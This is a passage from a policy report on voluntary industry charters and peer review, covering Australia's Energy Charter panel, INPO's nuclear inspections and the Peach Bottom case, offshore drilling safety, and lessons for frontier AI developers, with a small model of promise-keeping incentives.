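AGL, one of the 18 companies that published a disclosure that year, was enthusiastic about the charter at the time. Its *Charting the course for energy consumers* (2019) described the charter as a way of building a "laser-like focus on the customer". AGL's disclosure ran to about 30 pages and was meant to give an accurate baseline by setting out where the company was doing well, what it had learned from past experience and what it would work on next. Debt recovery was one of the areas it planned to work on the following year.

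On 11 October 2019, people at a public forum in Sydney brought up the debts of AGL's former customers, which the company sometimes sold to collection firms. Less than two weeks later, AGL told the panel in its *Supplementary information following public hearings* (2019) that its contracts would now forbid debt buyers to bankrupt anyone over a debt. It would also stop selling some vulnerable customers' debts, and it had asked the firms that had bought earlier debts to accept the bankruptcy ban voluntarily.

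The forum probably did not cause the new policy. AGL said that complaints from financial counsellors had prompted it to review its practices, and the ban on bankruptcies covered a sale scheduled for 30 September, before the forum. But the forum led AGL to explain the policy publicly, which gave counsellors something to quote if a debt buyer broke it. They still had to take most of the letter on trust, because the contracts were private and AGL's statement that debt buyers had rarely, if ever, bankrupted its customers relied on information from the debt buyers.

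AGL's disclosure also mentioned a commitment to close all its coal-fired power stations by 2050. Closures are easy to check, but the commitment was of little use to a panel that met every year because the deadline was three decades away.

Some companies had better numbers. The 2018 draft included an example from Australian Gas Infrastructure Group, which owns gas networks. In 2017 the company responded within two hours to 99% of the public's reports of gas leaks, on average across four states, and answered 85% of calls within 30 seconds. Readers can compare figures like these from year to year. The example also included price cuts of 7% and 3% for customers in Victoria, but these came with the regulator's final decisions on the networks' charges for the next five years, so they were not evidence that the company had done more than the law required.

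### The panel's three reviews

For its first review, in 2019, the panel read the disclosures, held public forums, invited written submissions and met the chief executives. It learned more from the meetings than from the disclosures, according to Powerlink's *Summary of findings from Independent Accountability Panel Report*. This was a good reason to keep holding the meetings, but it also suggests that the disclosures left out much of what customers would have wanted to know.

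The panel made 32 recommendations. Several of them, along with its comments on the disclosures, tried to close gaps that the charter's flexible wording had left open:

- The charter allowed each company to define its own customers. The panel suggested that "customer" should mean, first and foremost, the households and businesses that use the energy.
- Companies had cited things that the law already required of them, and the panel asked them to stop. It also discouraged detailed accounts of projects too new to have helped anyone.
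- The disclosures were hard to compare. The panel asked the companies to agree on a small set of shared measures, and noted that few of them had mentioned the regulator's existing benchmarks.
- It wanted companies to have their handling of complaints audited against the Australian and New Zealand standard. None of them had mentioned doing so.

The panel also asked companies to persuade their major shareholders not to give them instructions that conflicted with the charter, and to try to have any such instructions published. Of the panel's recommendations, this one came closest to addressing who could keep the charter's promises, because a company's owners can replace the chief executive who signed it.

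As Powerlink summarised them, the 32 recommendations addressed the signatories as a group, so a manager could read them all and conclude that most applied to someone else.

The second review was shorter and more focused than the first. The council had promised briefer disclosures, longer interviews with chief executives and a more targeted report. The panel could also draw on the previous year's recommendations, and companies had to measure their progress against them in their new disclosures, according to Energy Magazine.

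The panel thought the companies had supported customers well through the year's catastrophic bushfires but found their response to the COVID-19 pandemic more mixed. In its report, published in December 2020, it set two tests for the future: how well companies were preparing for a surge of unpaid bills once governments withdrew pandemic support, and what they were contributing to a stable, cheap and fair transition to net zero emissions. Petre warned that "a pass mark isn't good enough" for an essential service.

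The report made 15 recommendations, and ESD News' *Energy Charter review* printed some of them. Companies should use payment and usage data to find customers in difficulty before they fell into debt, instead of waiting for them to ask for help. They should work with governments to make sure everyone entitled to a bill concession received it. They should also state publicly how the move to net zero would benefit consumers.

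The panel's most demanding recommendation was that companies review all customers on payment or hardship plans, move them to the cheapest energy plan available and reduce their existing debts as if they had been on that plan all along. This would have been costly for a retailer, and an outsider could have checked it by counting the customers whose plans and debts had changed. Few of the 2019 recommendations were both costly to retailers and possible for outsiders to check.

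The third review, in December 2021, used much the same method. According to the charter's own announcement (The Energy Charter, 2021), the panel said the "true test" was whether companies worked together, and with governments and market bodies, on the industry's big problems. The companies promised to do so. But it is hard to tell when a company has failed this test, especially when it can blame a slow partner.

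### What the companies did with the advice

Announcements by the council and the charter describe later action that matches some of the panel's recommendations. Companies may have planned some of this work before the panel asked for it, so a match doesn't prove that the panel prompted the work.

| What the panel asked for | What followed |
|---|---|
| Disclosures of about 20 pages at most (2019) | The council promised shorter disclosures for 2020 |
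| A stronger customer voice in boardrooms (2019) | A guide to the options for boards, by 2021 |
| Equal attention to business customers (2019) | A national code for energy brokers, consultants and retailers, with over 40 signatories by 2021 |
| More attention to communities that host energy assets (2019) | A guide to working with landholders and communities, which companies wrote with the farming sector, by 2021 |
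| Earlier help for customers in difficulty (2019 and 2020) | A commitment of A$1.5 million in extra support, by 2021 |
| The cheapest plan and lower debts for all customers on hardship plans (2020) | Not among the achievements that the charter announced in 2021 |

Much of the right-hand column consists of guides and codes. They may have been useful, and a guide that farmers helped to write is probably better than one that a power company wrote alone. But a company can publish a guide without giving up any revenue, while the recommendation on hardship plans, which a consumer advocate would have looked for first, would have required retailers to give up some. The charter's announcement listed only key achievements, so individual companies may have acted on that recommendation without being mentioned.

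The charter's supporters saw real changes. In 2019 Energy Consumers Australia was pleased overall and said that the disclosures and chief executives' statements contained information that had never been public. By this measure the charter achieved something in its first year, since better information for outsiders is one of the main things a panel can offer. Two years later the Energy Users Association reported that energy companies were consulting it more often and better.

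The evidence that ordinary customers were treated better is weaker. In 2021 the council's new chair, Frank Tudor, cited research by Energy Consumers Australia showing that consumer satisfaction had continued to rise. That trend covered consumers across Australia, including customers of companies that had never signed the charter. It could be evidence for the charter only if signatories' customers had become more satisfied than others, and Tudor did not say that they had.

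### What environmentalists objected to

Environmental groups had a different complaint. Queensland Conservation Council (2019), which represents some 50 member groups, supported the principle that companies should supply energy "safely, sustainably and reliably", but objected that companies could decide what "sustainably" meant. Origin, for example, appeared to count gas as sustainable energy. The council wanted the word to refer to renewable sources such as solar and wind, and asked that the charter use the United Nations' definition of sustainable development as meeting present needs without harming future generations' ability to meet theirs.

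That definition alone would not have settled the argument. The 2018 draft of the charter used almost the same words, but it also listed the financial health of energy companies as part of sustainability. Under a definition that broad, a gas company could truthfully describe its ordinary business as sustainable.

The environmentalists praised Origin for planning to stop using coal and halve its direct emissions by 2032. They criticised AGL for not planning to close its coal-fired stations until 2050, twenty years later than they thought the Paris climate agreement required. They also argued that AGL's solar offer locked renters in and left them worse off than a cheaper green electricity plan would.

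Their main proposal was to tie executives' pay to measured results, such as emissions, the share of income that poor households spend on energy, and the number of fossil fuel workers who find equally good jobs. The panel took up part of this in its first report. It asked companies for a clear position on sustainability, current emissions figures and future targets. It also favoured tying managers' pay to customer satisfaction, but warned that badly designed incentives could lead to worse results for customers.

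### Why the membership changed

The charter grew from 17 companies at its launch to 19 by the end of 2019. The panel's second report called on other energy companies to join. Around the same time, AGL and Origin told the panel that they were leaving. Petre said that the panel was "extremely disappointed" and that the withdrawal showed "poor leadership".

The panel's statement, as ESD News reported it, did not say why AGL and Origin left, and the companies do not seem to have explained their decision publicly in any detail. They may have left because of cost. Three of the four recommendations that ESD News printed concerned customers' debts, hardship plans or concessions, which are largely a retailer's responsibility, and a retailer that forgives debts bears a cost that its competitors outside the charter do not. However, AGL and Origin decided to leave before the report came out, so those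 recommendations could have influenced them only if they had seen them in advance. The panel's first report had already asked for stricter hardship standards, but there is no evidence that it caused them to leave either.

Network companies had less reason to leave. Rivals cannot win their customers with lower prices, and many of the charter's demands overlapped with what they already did. Essential Energy, which runs a network in New South Wales, consulted more than 3,000 customers in two rounds before sending the regulator its plans for 2019 to 2024. In Victoria, AusNet Services had set up a forum under a former state minister for consumer affairs to negotiate its plans on customers' behalf before the regulator assessed them. For companies like these, a charter about listening to customers added little cost and might have helped them make their case to the regulator.

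By late 2021 most signatories were network companies, and the number of retailers had fallen. Energy Consumers Australia's *Submission to the Independent Accountability Panel on the 2021 Energy Charter Disclosures* (2021) pointed out that most signatories might now have limited ability to deal directly with customers. It raised the concern that this would make it harder for companies along the supply chain to work together, a key premise of the charter. The panel could ask signatories to identify households in financial trouble, but retailers held most of those households' payment records.

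This was not visible in the number of signatories. In December 2021 the charter announced that it had 23 full signatories, including four that had joined that year, which made it look healthier than ever. (Nineteen companies less two, plus four, makes 21, so the charter had either gained other members or begun to count differently.) One signatory filed no disclosure that year. Energy Consumers Australia did not name it, which was lenient in a scheme that relied mainly on publicity.

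Competition does not fully explain which companies belong to the charter. EnergyAustralia competed with AGL and Origin for the same customers but was still publishing disclosures under the charter in 2025.

### Each company gets its own panel

In 2022 the chief executives held a strategic review of the charter's first three years. Powerlink, which runs Queensland's high-voltage network, says they agreed during the review to "decentralise" accountability. Powerlink made its existing customer panel the main judge of its disclosure. It also began work on a scorecard, ways for the panel to give feedback, and direct contact between the panel and Powerlink's chief executive, and planned to strengthen all three in 2023.

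Powerlink does not explain in its account why the chief executives made the change. The shift in membership suggests two reasons, though both are guesses. Network companies already had customer panels or similar groups, and may have seen little point in paying for a national panel to ask them much the same questions. They may also have wanted advice tailored to their own business rather than recommendations for a whole industry. The timing was also convenient, because Petre and her colleagues were in the last year of the term for which the council had appointed them.

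The new arrangement has some advantages. A customer panel that deals with one company throughout the year can learn far more about it than three or four part-time outsiders who review about twenty companies every spring. It can notice within months that a manager has forgotten a promise. If it reports directly to the chief executive, it may get an answer within weeks, while the national panel had to wait for the next round of disclosures.

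But a company's own panel has no other companies to compare it with. Powerlink partly addressed this with a joint forum at which its chief executive and the head of CS Energy, a Queensland electricity generator, answered questions together, though this covered only two companies in one state. The national panel could see that none of the signatories had mentioned auditing its complaints process. It could also criticise companies by name when they left, as it did with AGL and Origin, whereas members of a company's panel depend on that company for their access and role.

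Customers can also go from judging the report to helping write it. On its page about The Energy Charter, the network company Endeavour Energy says that its board and executives shape and approve the yearly disclosure, and that it works with a committee of customers and stakeholders to make sure the report reflects customers' needs. The committee may well improve the report, but it would find it awkward to criticise something it had helped prepare.

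As in the American chemical programme, the panel's creators could take away its role without approval from a public authority or anyone else outside the industry. They were more open about the change than the chemical association had been, and they replaced the panel. The regulator still controlled the network companies' charges, and energy law still applied to everyone.

The charter itself was still in place in 2025. CS Energy said that year that signatories accounted for themselves through annual public disclosures and engagement with each company's customer or community council. Endeavour Energy and EnergyAustralia also published disclosures in 2025.

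EnergyAustralia's *2025 The Energy Charter Disclosure* (2025) reports that the company helped 35,756 customers get government assistance, worth an average of A$433 each. That comes to about A$15.5 million for roughly 2% of the company's 1.5 million customers. In 2020, the panel had asked for a system that would reach every customer entitled to a concession. Judging how close the company came to that also requires knowing how many customers were eligible.

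## Nuclear peer review in the United States and its offshore oil counterpart

The Energy Charter's panel relied on disclosures and interviews, and companies could ignore its advice. American nuclear power companies accept a far more intrusive check. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team into each plant for two weeks at a time, and a bad result can raise the owner's insurance premiums or help end its managers' careers. INPO's inspectors are its own staff and employees of other nuclear companies, and it has no panel of outsiders.

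The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had called for strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own as well. The companies also had a selfish reason to act, because one company's accident could ruin the business for all of them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls them "hostages of each other", a phrase he takes from Joseph Rees's history of the institute.

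Companies in that position may hide bad news as readily as they fix its cause. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

### How INPO reviews a plant

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). The board consists mainly of utility chief executives, and each utility pays according to the number of reactors it owns. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) examined INPO's methods as a possible model for offshore drilling. At that time, INPO had about 400 employees and a yearly budget of about $99 million, and it inspected 66 sites with 104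 reactors every two years.

An INPO inspection team has about 20 members. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data and then two weeks on site, examining operations, maintenance, engineering and training. They watch crews do simulator exercises and, if the timing allows, start up or shut down the reactor. Writing the report and reviewing it with INPO's president takes another week or two. The plant has to respond with a plan for each problem, and INPO follows up more closely at plants that perform badly.

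The borrowed staff are a large part of why this works. An engineer from another plant knows where a crew is likely to cut corners, and can take good ideas back to their own plant. INPO also matches industry salaries, which public agencies usually cannot afford to do. It avoids checklists in its reports to discourage box-ticking. INPO's teams watch what people do, whereas some verifiers in the chemical industry confirmed only that a company had an emergency plan.

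### What a poor rating costs

INPO grades each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

Once a year INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and shows them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it at the meeting. At a larger dinner, INPO announces only the plants with a 1, an honour that one former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award. Executives may offer to lend staff to a struggling plant. King and Lenox thought that such peer pressure might make a charter work without formal penalties, but chemical companies rated themselves, whereas INPO grades every nuclear plant on the same scale.

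Utilities also pay less to insure sites with top grades. They insure against damage, decontamination and lost power through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, so if one plant has an expensive accident, the others help to pay. INPO membership is voluntary in law, but leaving would be very expensive. A utility that left would have to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would replace INPO's oversight, and NEIL's board would probably discuss withdrawing its cover. No utility had tried this when the National Commission wrote.

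The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, does its own inspections and can shut down a plant. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year to discuss trends and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

| Who | What INPO lets them see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of member utilities | Every site's grade | Press the poor performer, lend it staff |
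| NEIL | The grades, at INPO's office, without copies | Change premiums, withdraw cover |
| NRC | General trends, and warnings about serious problems | Fine the owner, order a shutdown |
| The public | Neither grades nor reports | Rely on the NRC's own inspections |

### Peach Bottom

The National Commission presents Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's plant in Pennsylvania, as the case that established INPO's authority. In its account, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant, and INPO's criticism then led to several top executives losing their jobs. Documents from the time support the claim about the executives better than the claim about the shutdown. The most detailed is a January 1988 letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board. Austin (1988) forwarded it to the NRC on the company's behalf.

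In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining. They told the company's two top executives that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, and that plant managers believed headquarters might overturn any strict measures they took. The evaluators returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were so defensive at the meeting to discuss the results that Pate followed up with a special letter.

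The National Commission says that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom went on running for 15 months.

The federal regulator had no more success. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, which it attributed partly to complacency, according to a later NRC document. Its executive director wrote to the company's chief executive that month, and its chairman met him in November. The company started two improvement programmes and moved an experienced manager to the plant. In October 1986 INPO saw enough progress to raise the plant's grade to a 4.

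The company had meanwhile hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. The operators resented the engineers, who reported what they saw to the company's management and, when that failed, to the NRC. According to *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), the NRC received information in March 1987 that operators had slept on duty and sometimes left the control room area unattended. Its investigators soon confirmed this, and on 31 March it ordered the plant to shut down.

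Pate's chronology gives the same reason for the shutdown and does not mention operators sleeping before then. INPO's teams had been right about the weak supervision that let operators sleep, but they came for scheduled visits, whereas the engineers worked the shifts. Many of the problems occurred overnight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

INPO had more influence once the plant was idle. It formed a panel of five industry advisers at the chief executive's request, but in August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting them. Pate then told the board's committee that the plan might well win permission to restart, but the improvements were unlikely to last because nothing fundamental had changed at headquarters. In September INPO rated Peach Bottom 5 again.

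Even then the company withheld information from INPO. In December its chief operating officer resisted letting the institute see the results of an internal investigation. Pate insisted, and an INPO manager read a stack of interview records seven inches thick. Witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

The following month, Pate bypassed the chief executive and wrote to the board. He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters seemed to have suffered. He wanted new leaders from outside the company, and he asked the chief executive to give the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. Pate made this request openly and the company delivered the letter itself, although Trout describes INPO as leaking damning information to the regulator. In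 its covering note, the company accepted full responsibility and said that the letter raised no new substantive issues.

Several top executives lost their jobs. The transcript of a later NRC meeting, at which the company reported on its progress towards a restart, lists Joseph Paquette as chairman and chief executive. The NRC approved the restart in April 1989, two years after the shutdown. The Los Angeles Times put the cost to the company at about $250 million, for plant modifications, replacement power and its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history.

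The fine was therefore a tiny part of the cost. While its reactors were earning money, Philadelphia Electric had responded to INPO's criticism with improvement programmes that did not change how its operators behaved. Its directors had much more reason to listen once the NRC had closed the plant and could decide when it reopened. INPO's detailed knowledge of the plant still mattered, because INPO could tell the directors that the trouble lay at headquarters when their own managers were blaming the operators.

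### Whether INPO made plants safer

By 2011 automatic emergency shutdowns in the nuclear industry had become much less frequent, plants ran more efficiently, and what the National Commission calls collective radiation accident rates had fallen by a factor of six since the 1980s. The commission concluded that INPO appeared to have helped. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho in 2026 that INPO's process was far more intrusive than anything his own agency did.

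It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Researchers could compare Responsible Care's members with other chemical companies, but every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare. The government was also tightening regulation after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience with their reactors. Camacho cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output to INPO's work, but any such model depends on assumptions about how the plants would have run without INPO. The absence of another accident like Three Mile Island is also weak evidence on its own, since such accidents are rare.

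A change of ownership provides a better comparison, though it tests a different cause. When states restructured their electricity markets, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with those at reactors that were not sold. She found that safety improved after the sales, despite some policymakers' fears that the new owners would neglect it, and that the plants generated more electricity. INPO covered both groups, so its presence alone cannot explain the difference.

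One likely explanation is that safe reactors are usually profitable. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. An owner that sells power on the open market bears that cost directly, while a regulated utility may be able to pass some of it on to its customers. Wolak and Taylor credit INPO with close monitoring and strong incentives, but they argue that restructuring has created new conflicts between public safety and owners' financial interests, and that safety regulation may have to change in response. Hausman's results suggest that such conflicts had not made plants less safe on average by the time she wrote. But she noted that some ageing plants might have trouble staying profitable, and an owner planning to close a plant has less to gain from maintaining it.

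INPO's success is now affecting the regulation that supports it. The White House has directed the NRC to shift resources from oversight to licensing, and Nieh has justified fewer plant inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. His praise for INPO is well informed, but it also helps him defend the cuts. At Peach Bottom, INPO could not get the company to change until the NRC intervened. An NRC that relies on INPO to find problems may be slower to intervene.

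### What confidentiality achieves and what it costs

INPO keeps its grades and reports from the public so that plants will be frank. Managers have less reason to hide mistakes from inspectors when they expect only advice from other engineers than when they know a report will reach newspapers and lawyers. INPO also shares the lessons from one plant's mistakes with all the others through a private website, after removing the plant's name. Companies might well share fewer mistakes if every one became public.

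This is a stronger case for secrecy than the American chemical association could make when companies owned their verifiers' reports, because the people who can punish a bad nuclear plant see the results, or at least hear about the worst ones. The NRC also publishes its own inspection findings, so the public does not depend entirely on INPO.

But outsiders cannot check INPO's judgement. When more than 80% of sites receive one of the top two grades, the public cannot tell whether the plants are very good or the graders are lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants with too little rigour and scepticism. It has also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. INPO could respond by publishing grades after a delay, for example of ten years. That would embarrass few serving managers and let researchers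 test whether low grades predicted trouble.

The Peach Bottom letter gives an idea of what such records could reveal. Pate labeled it private and confidential, but its markings show that it reached the NRC's public files through a freedom-of-information request. Without the letter, outsiders would find it much harder to question the account that INPO's warnings led to the shutdown.

### An institute for offshore oil

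On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while working on a well for BP. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for months. The National Commission that investigated recommended stronger government oversight and an industry safety institute modelled on INPO.

The companies involved had some safety measures in place. BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, but low rates of minor injuries are a poor guide to whether a refinery will explode. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery had killed 15 people in 2005, and investigators found that the company had focused on workers' personal safety at the expense of process safety, meaning the equipment and procedures that prevent major accidents.

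Transocean, the owner of the Deepwater Horizon, commissioned a survey of the rig's crew in March 2010, five weeks before the rig exploded. The reviewers judged the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management, but they also found that 46% of the crew thought some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

The commission thought an INPO for oil was possible because the industry had the money and a shared interest in avoiding another spill. The government also controlled access to the seabed, so it could make membership of an institute a condition of drilling. But the commission recognised several obstacles. Nuclear plants stayed in one place and used only a few reactor designs, while drilling companies moved between wells and used many technologies. Drilling companies also worried about trade secrets and antitrust claims. The commission answered the claim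 that oil companies were too divided to cooperate by noting that nuclear utilities had reportedly been just as fragmented before Three Mile Island.

It did not think such an institute could replace regulation, and gave two examples of voluntary schemes that had failed to do so. From 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which the agency's chairman ended as a failure in 2008. Electric utilities had their own voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash when a dam in Tennessee failed that year and released more than a billion gallons of it.

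The commission also insisted that the new institute operate separately from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, which lobbied for oil companies and had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. The industry nevertheless set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside API.

The Center relies on outside audit firms and a federal rule rather than sending its own teams to inspect rigs the way INPO does at nuclear plants. Operators in federal waters must have a safety and environmental management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards. Since June 2015 an independent, accredited firm has had to lead the audit of that system. Offshore's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates* reported that the operator gives the audit report to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, the federal regulator, which holds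 the operator responsible for fixing any problems. The regulator approved the Center as the first body to accredit the audit firms, and at the time it was the only one.

This gives the audits legal backing, and the regulator sees each report, which is more than INPO shares with the NRC. But API wrote the recommended practice that the federal rules adopted in 2010, and its Center decides which firms may audit companies against those rules. API's *Advancing Safety and Sustainability Offshore Through COS* presents accreditation as an additional layer of quality assurance. A sceptic would reply that API has an interest in audits that make stricter regulation look unnecessary.

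A National Academies committee concluded in 2012 that audits do not improve safety by themselves, since the company must also spot trends and correct problems. It added that a truly independent internal audit might work better than one by an outside firm, because it makes the company take responsibility for its own safety. This view is hard to reconcile with Peach Bottom, where managers defended themselves for years, although the committee did specify that the internal audit should be independent.

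Membership of the Center for Offshore Safety is voluntary. By 2022 its members accounted for about 75% of the offshore industry, measured by hours worked, and it had accredited five audit firms, according to World Oil (2022). It had also changed a membership model under which API members paid separate dues, in order to attract more companies. The Center issues certificates to companies that pass an audit, and has since extended these to offshore wind and to operations outside American federal waters.

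The main criticism came in May 2016 from another National Academies report, which called for a body devoted to safety and the environment "with no advocacy role", as Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016) explained. According to WorkBoat's *Offshore safety culture reform must go further*, the Center could become that body if API gave it up, and every organisation working offshore should then have to join.

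The Center's director replied in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016) that the Center had already put several of the recommended programmes in place and had shared new technology and practices with companies that were not members. He added that he would love everyone to join. His reply is a fair defence of the Center's work, but it does not answer the objection that the Center belongs to a lobby.

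INPO also depends on its industry for money and directors, but the Center's parent is an association that tells Congress its members are safe. Such an association would find it awkward to own a body that gives some of those members a failing grade. The Center also lacks the other things that made INPO effective: grades that rival chief executives see, and an insurer that uses them to set premiums. The National Commission had suggested that companies report their audit scores to their boards and insurers, which would have partly made up for this.

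The Center's effect on drilling safety is hard to measure because the federal rule covers members and non-members alike, and blowouts on the scale of Deepwater Horizon are too rare to compare between the two groups. API could at least show how members' audit results compare with those of other operators.

### How far the likeness to AI holds

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that AI developers can learn from nuclear power and aviation, where lives depend on safety and consortia of companies have been key to improving it. The companies also have expertise and resources that can help to control new risks. The paper concludes that voluntary initiatives could reduce the risks from frontier AI without overburdening firms. It draws four lessons from each industry and turns them into five recommendations for consortia and two for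 national regulators. These consortia include the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and a larger group convened by the American government's AI safety institute.

Their evidence includes incident statistics, case histories and experts' assessments, but they chose two industries in which voluntary cooperation had worked. Such cases can show how a scheme might succeed, but not how often schemes do. A sample that included Responsible Care or the Center for Offshore Safety would look less encouraging. Nuclear operators and airlines also need a public regulator's permission to operate. Whether the lessons carry over depends on how closely AI developers resemble these companies, above all in how much they compete, how much one company's accident harms the others, and how well they can measure safety.

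AI developers compete with each other more than nuclear utilities did when INPO began, but the importance of this difference is easy to overstate. Most utilities then had their own territory and did not compete for customers, so they could lend engineers to each other without helping a competitor. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and an inspector on loan would be a competitor's employee. Yet airlines also compete for passengers, and their crews report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. The reactors in Hausman's study also became safer after their owners entered competitive markets.

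However, in competition and secrecy, AI developers look more like the drilling companies that worried about their trade secrets than like reactor owners. A reactor owner earns more when its plant runs without interruption and does not need a secret design to sell electricity. An AI developer that delays a model for more safety tests may lose customers to a rival that releases first, and inspectors would see work it wants to keep from that rival. RAND, which studied seven American compliance regimes as possible models for AI security, notes that competitive pressure raises doubts about self-regulation by AI companies.

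An accident at one company does seem to harm others in its industry to some extent. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan stopped an expected nuclear revival in the United States and led Germany to abandon nuclear power. Trout expects an AI disaster to have a similar effect on the whole AI industry, and notes that fatal crashes have reduced demand for air travel. He admits that no comparable AI accident had happened when he wrote. The public might instead blame only the company responsible, particularly if people value the AI products they use every day, as patients value their medicines.

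Trout also raises the unilateralist's curse, a problem that good intentions would not solve. Suppose ten developers each judge honestly whether a system is safe to release. If any one of them can release it alone, the decision falls to the most optimistic, who may well be wrong. The more developers there are, the more likely one of them is to make this mistake. Sharing information before a release would reduce the danger, but Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

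The history of nuclear insurance suggests that sharing liability for accidents is not enough to make companies monitor one another. From 1975, federal law required reactor owners to contribute to the cost of a major accident at any plant, but only after it happened. They created INPO and their mutual insurer only after Three Mile Island. Trout therefore proposes that the government require AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they own, which would charge them in advance and monitor their behavior. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he states that it did not fund his research.

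New reactor companies may be a closer match for AI developers than the old utilities. Many come from Silicon Valley and have never run a plant. Of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Aalo Atomics, for example, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Others may join as they come closer to operating, since insurers consult INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor. These companies face the same shared risk as the utilities, but so far that has not been enough to get most of them to join.

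The comparison between nuclear power and AI is weakest on agreed measures of safety. INPO can count unplanned shutdowns, record workers' radiation exposure and test safety systems. In its comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says that AI has no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or even the risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* adds that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

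Outsiders can already grade the developers' written safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and found a median score of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every point would have scored 54%, so most could improve considerably by copying one another. But these scores measure only what a policy contains, and a developer might not follow even an excellent policy.

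INPO set up its own inspection process a few years after its founding, once it had studied what to inspect and how. AI developers could do the same, but they would have less time to learn from each system, because a developer may replace its leading model within months, while a nuclear plant runs for decades with much the same reactor.

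## How competition and secrecy affect the incentive to keep a promise

AI developers compete more directly than nuclear utilities did and have more secrets to protect. A small model helps show how these conditions affect a charter.

Suppose a firm has promised to test every product for a month before selling it, and is now deciding whether to skip the test.

1. Skipping it saves the cost of the test, *c*.
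2. It also puts the firm ahead of rivals that keep the promise. The lead is worth *r*.
3. Outsiders find out with probability *p*.
4. If they do, the firm pays a sanction, *s*. It also bears its own share, *h*, of the reputation that the whole industry loses.

The firm gains *c + r* for certain and can expect to lose *p(s + h)*. It keeps the promise when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

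p(s + h) ≥ c + r

In an invented example, the test costs $10 million, the firm's share of the lost reputation is $40 million, and the charter has no sanction. Without a race, *r* is zero, and the firm keeps its promise if the chance of discovery is at least 10/40, or 0.25. If skipping the test brings a lead worth $20 million, the chance must be at least 30/40, or 0.75. If secrecy holds the chance of discovery at 0.2, then with the same lead the sanction and the lost reputation must total at least $150 million, so the sanction must be at least $110 million.

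| Invented example (c = 10, h = 40) | Lowest chance of discovery that works with no sanction | Lowest sanction that works if the chance is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No race (r = 0) | 0.25 | 10 |
| Race (r = 20) | 0.75 | 110 |
| Fiercer race (r = 40) | None, since even certain discovery is too weak | 210 |

Competition and secrecy each strengthen the other's effect on the incentive to break a promise. If a breach has a 20% chance of being discovered, every extra million that a lead is worth adds five million to the sanction the charter needs to deter it.

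### What an independent panel can change

A panel mainly affects the chance that a broken promise is discovered. In the race with a lead worth 20, raising that chance from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the sanction needed to deter a breach from 110 to 20. To raise the chance of discovery, the panel has to see more than the firm chooses to disclose, and the promise has to be more precise than the American chemical code's "ongoing reduction" of waste.

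The panel can also strengthen the sanction by naming the firm, because customers, journalists and legislators then know whom to blame. A report on the signatories as a group gives outsiders much less to act on.

But a panel cannot change the value of a lead, which depends on how easily customers switch and how much a firm can earn by being first. It can also do little to lower the cost of the test, beyond spreading cheaper methods.

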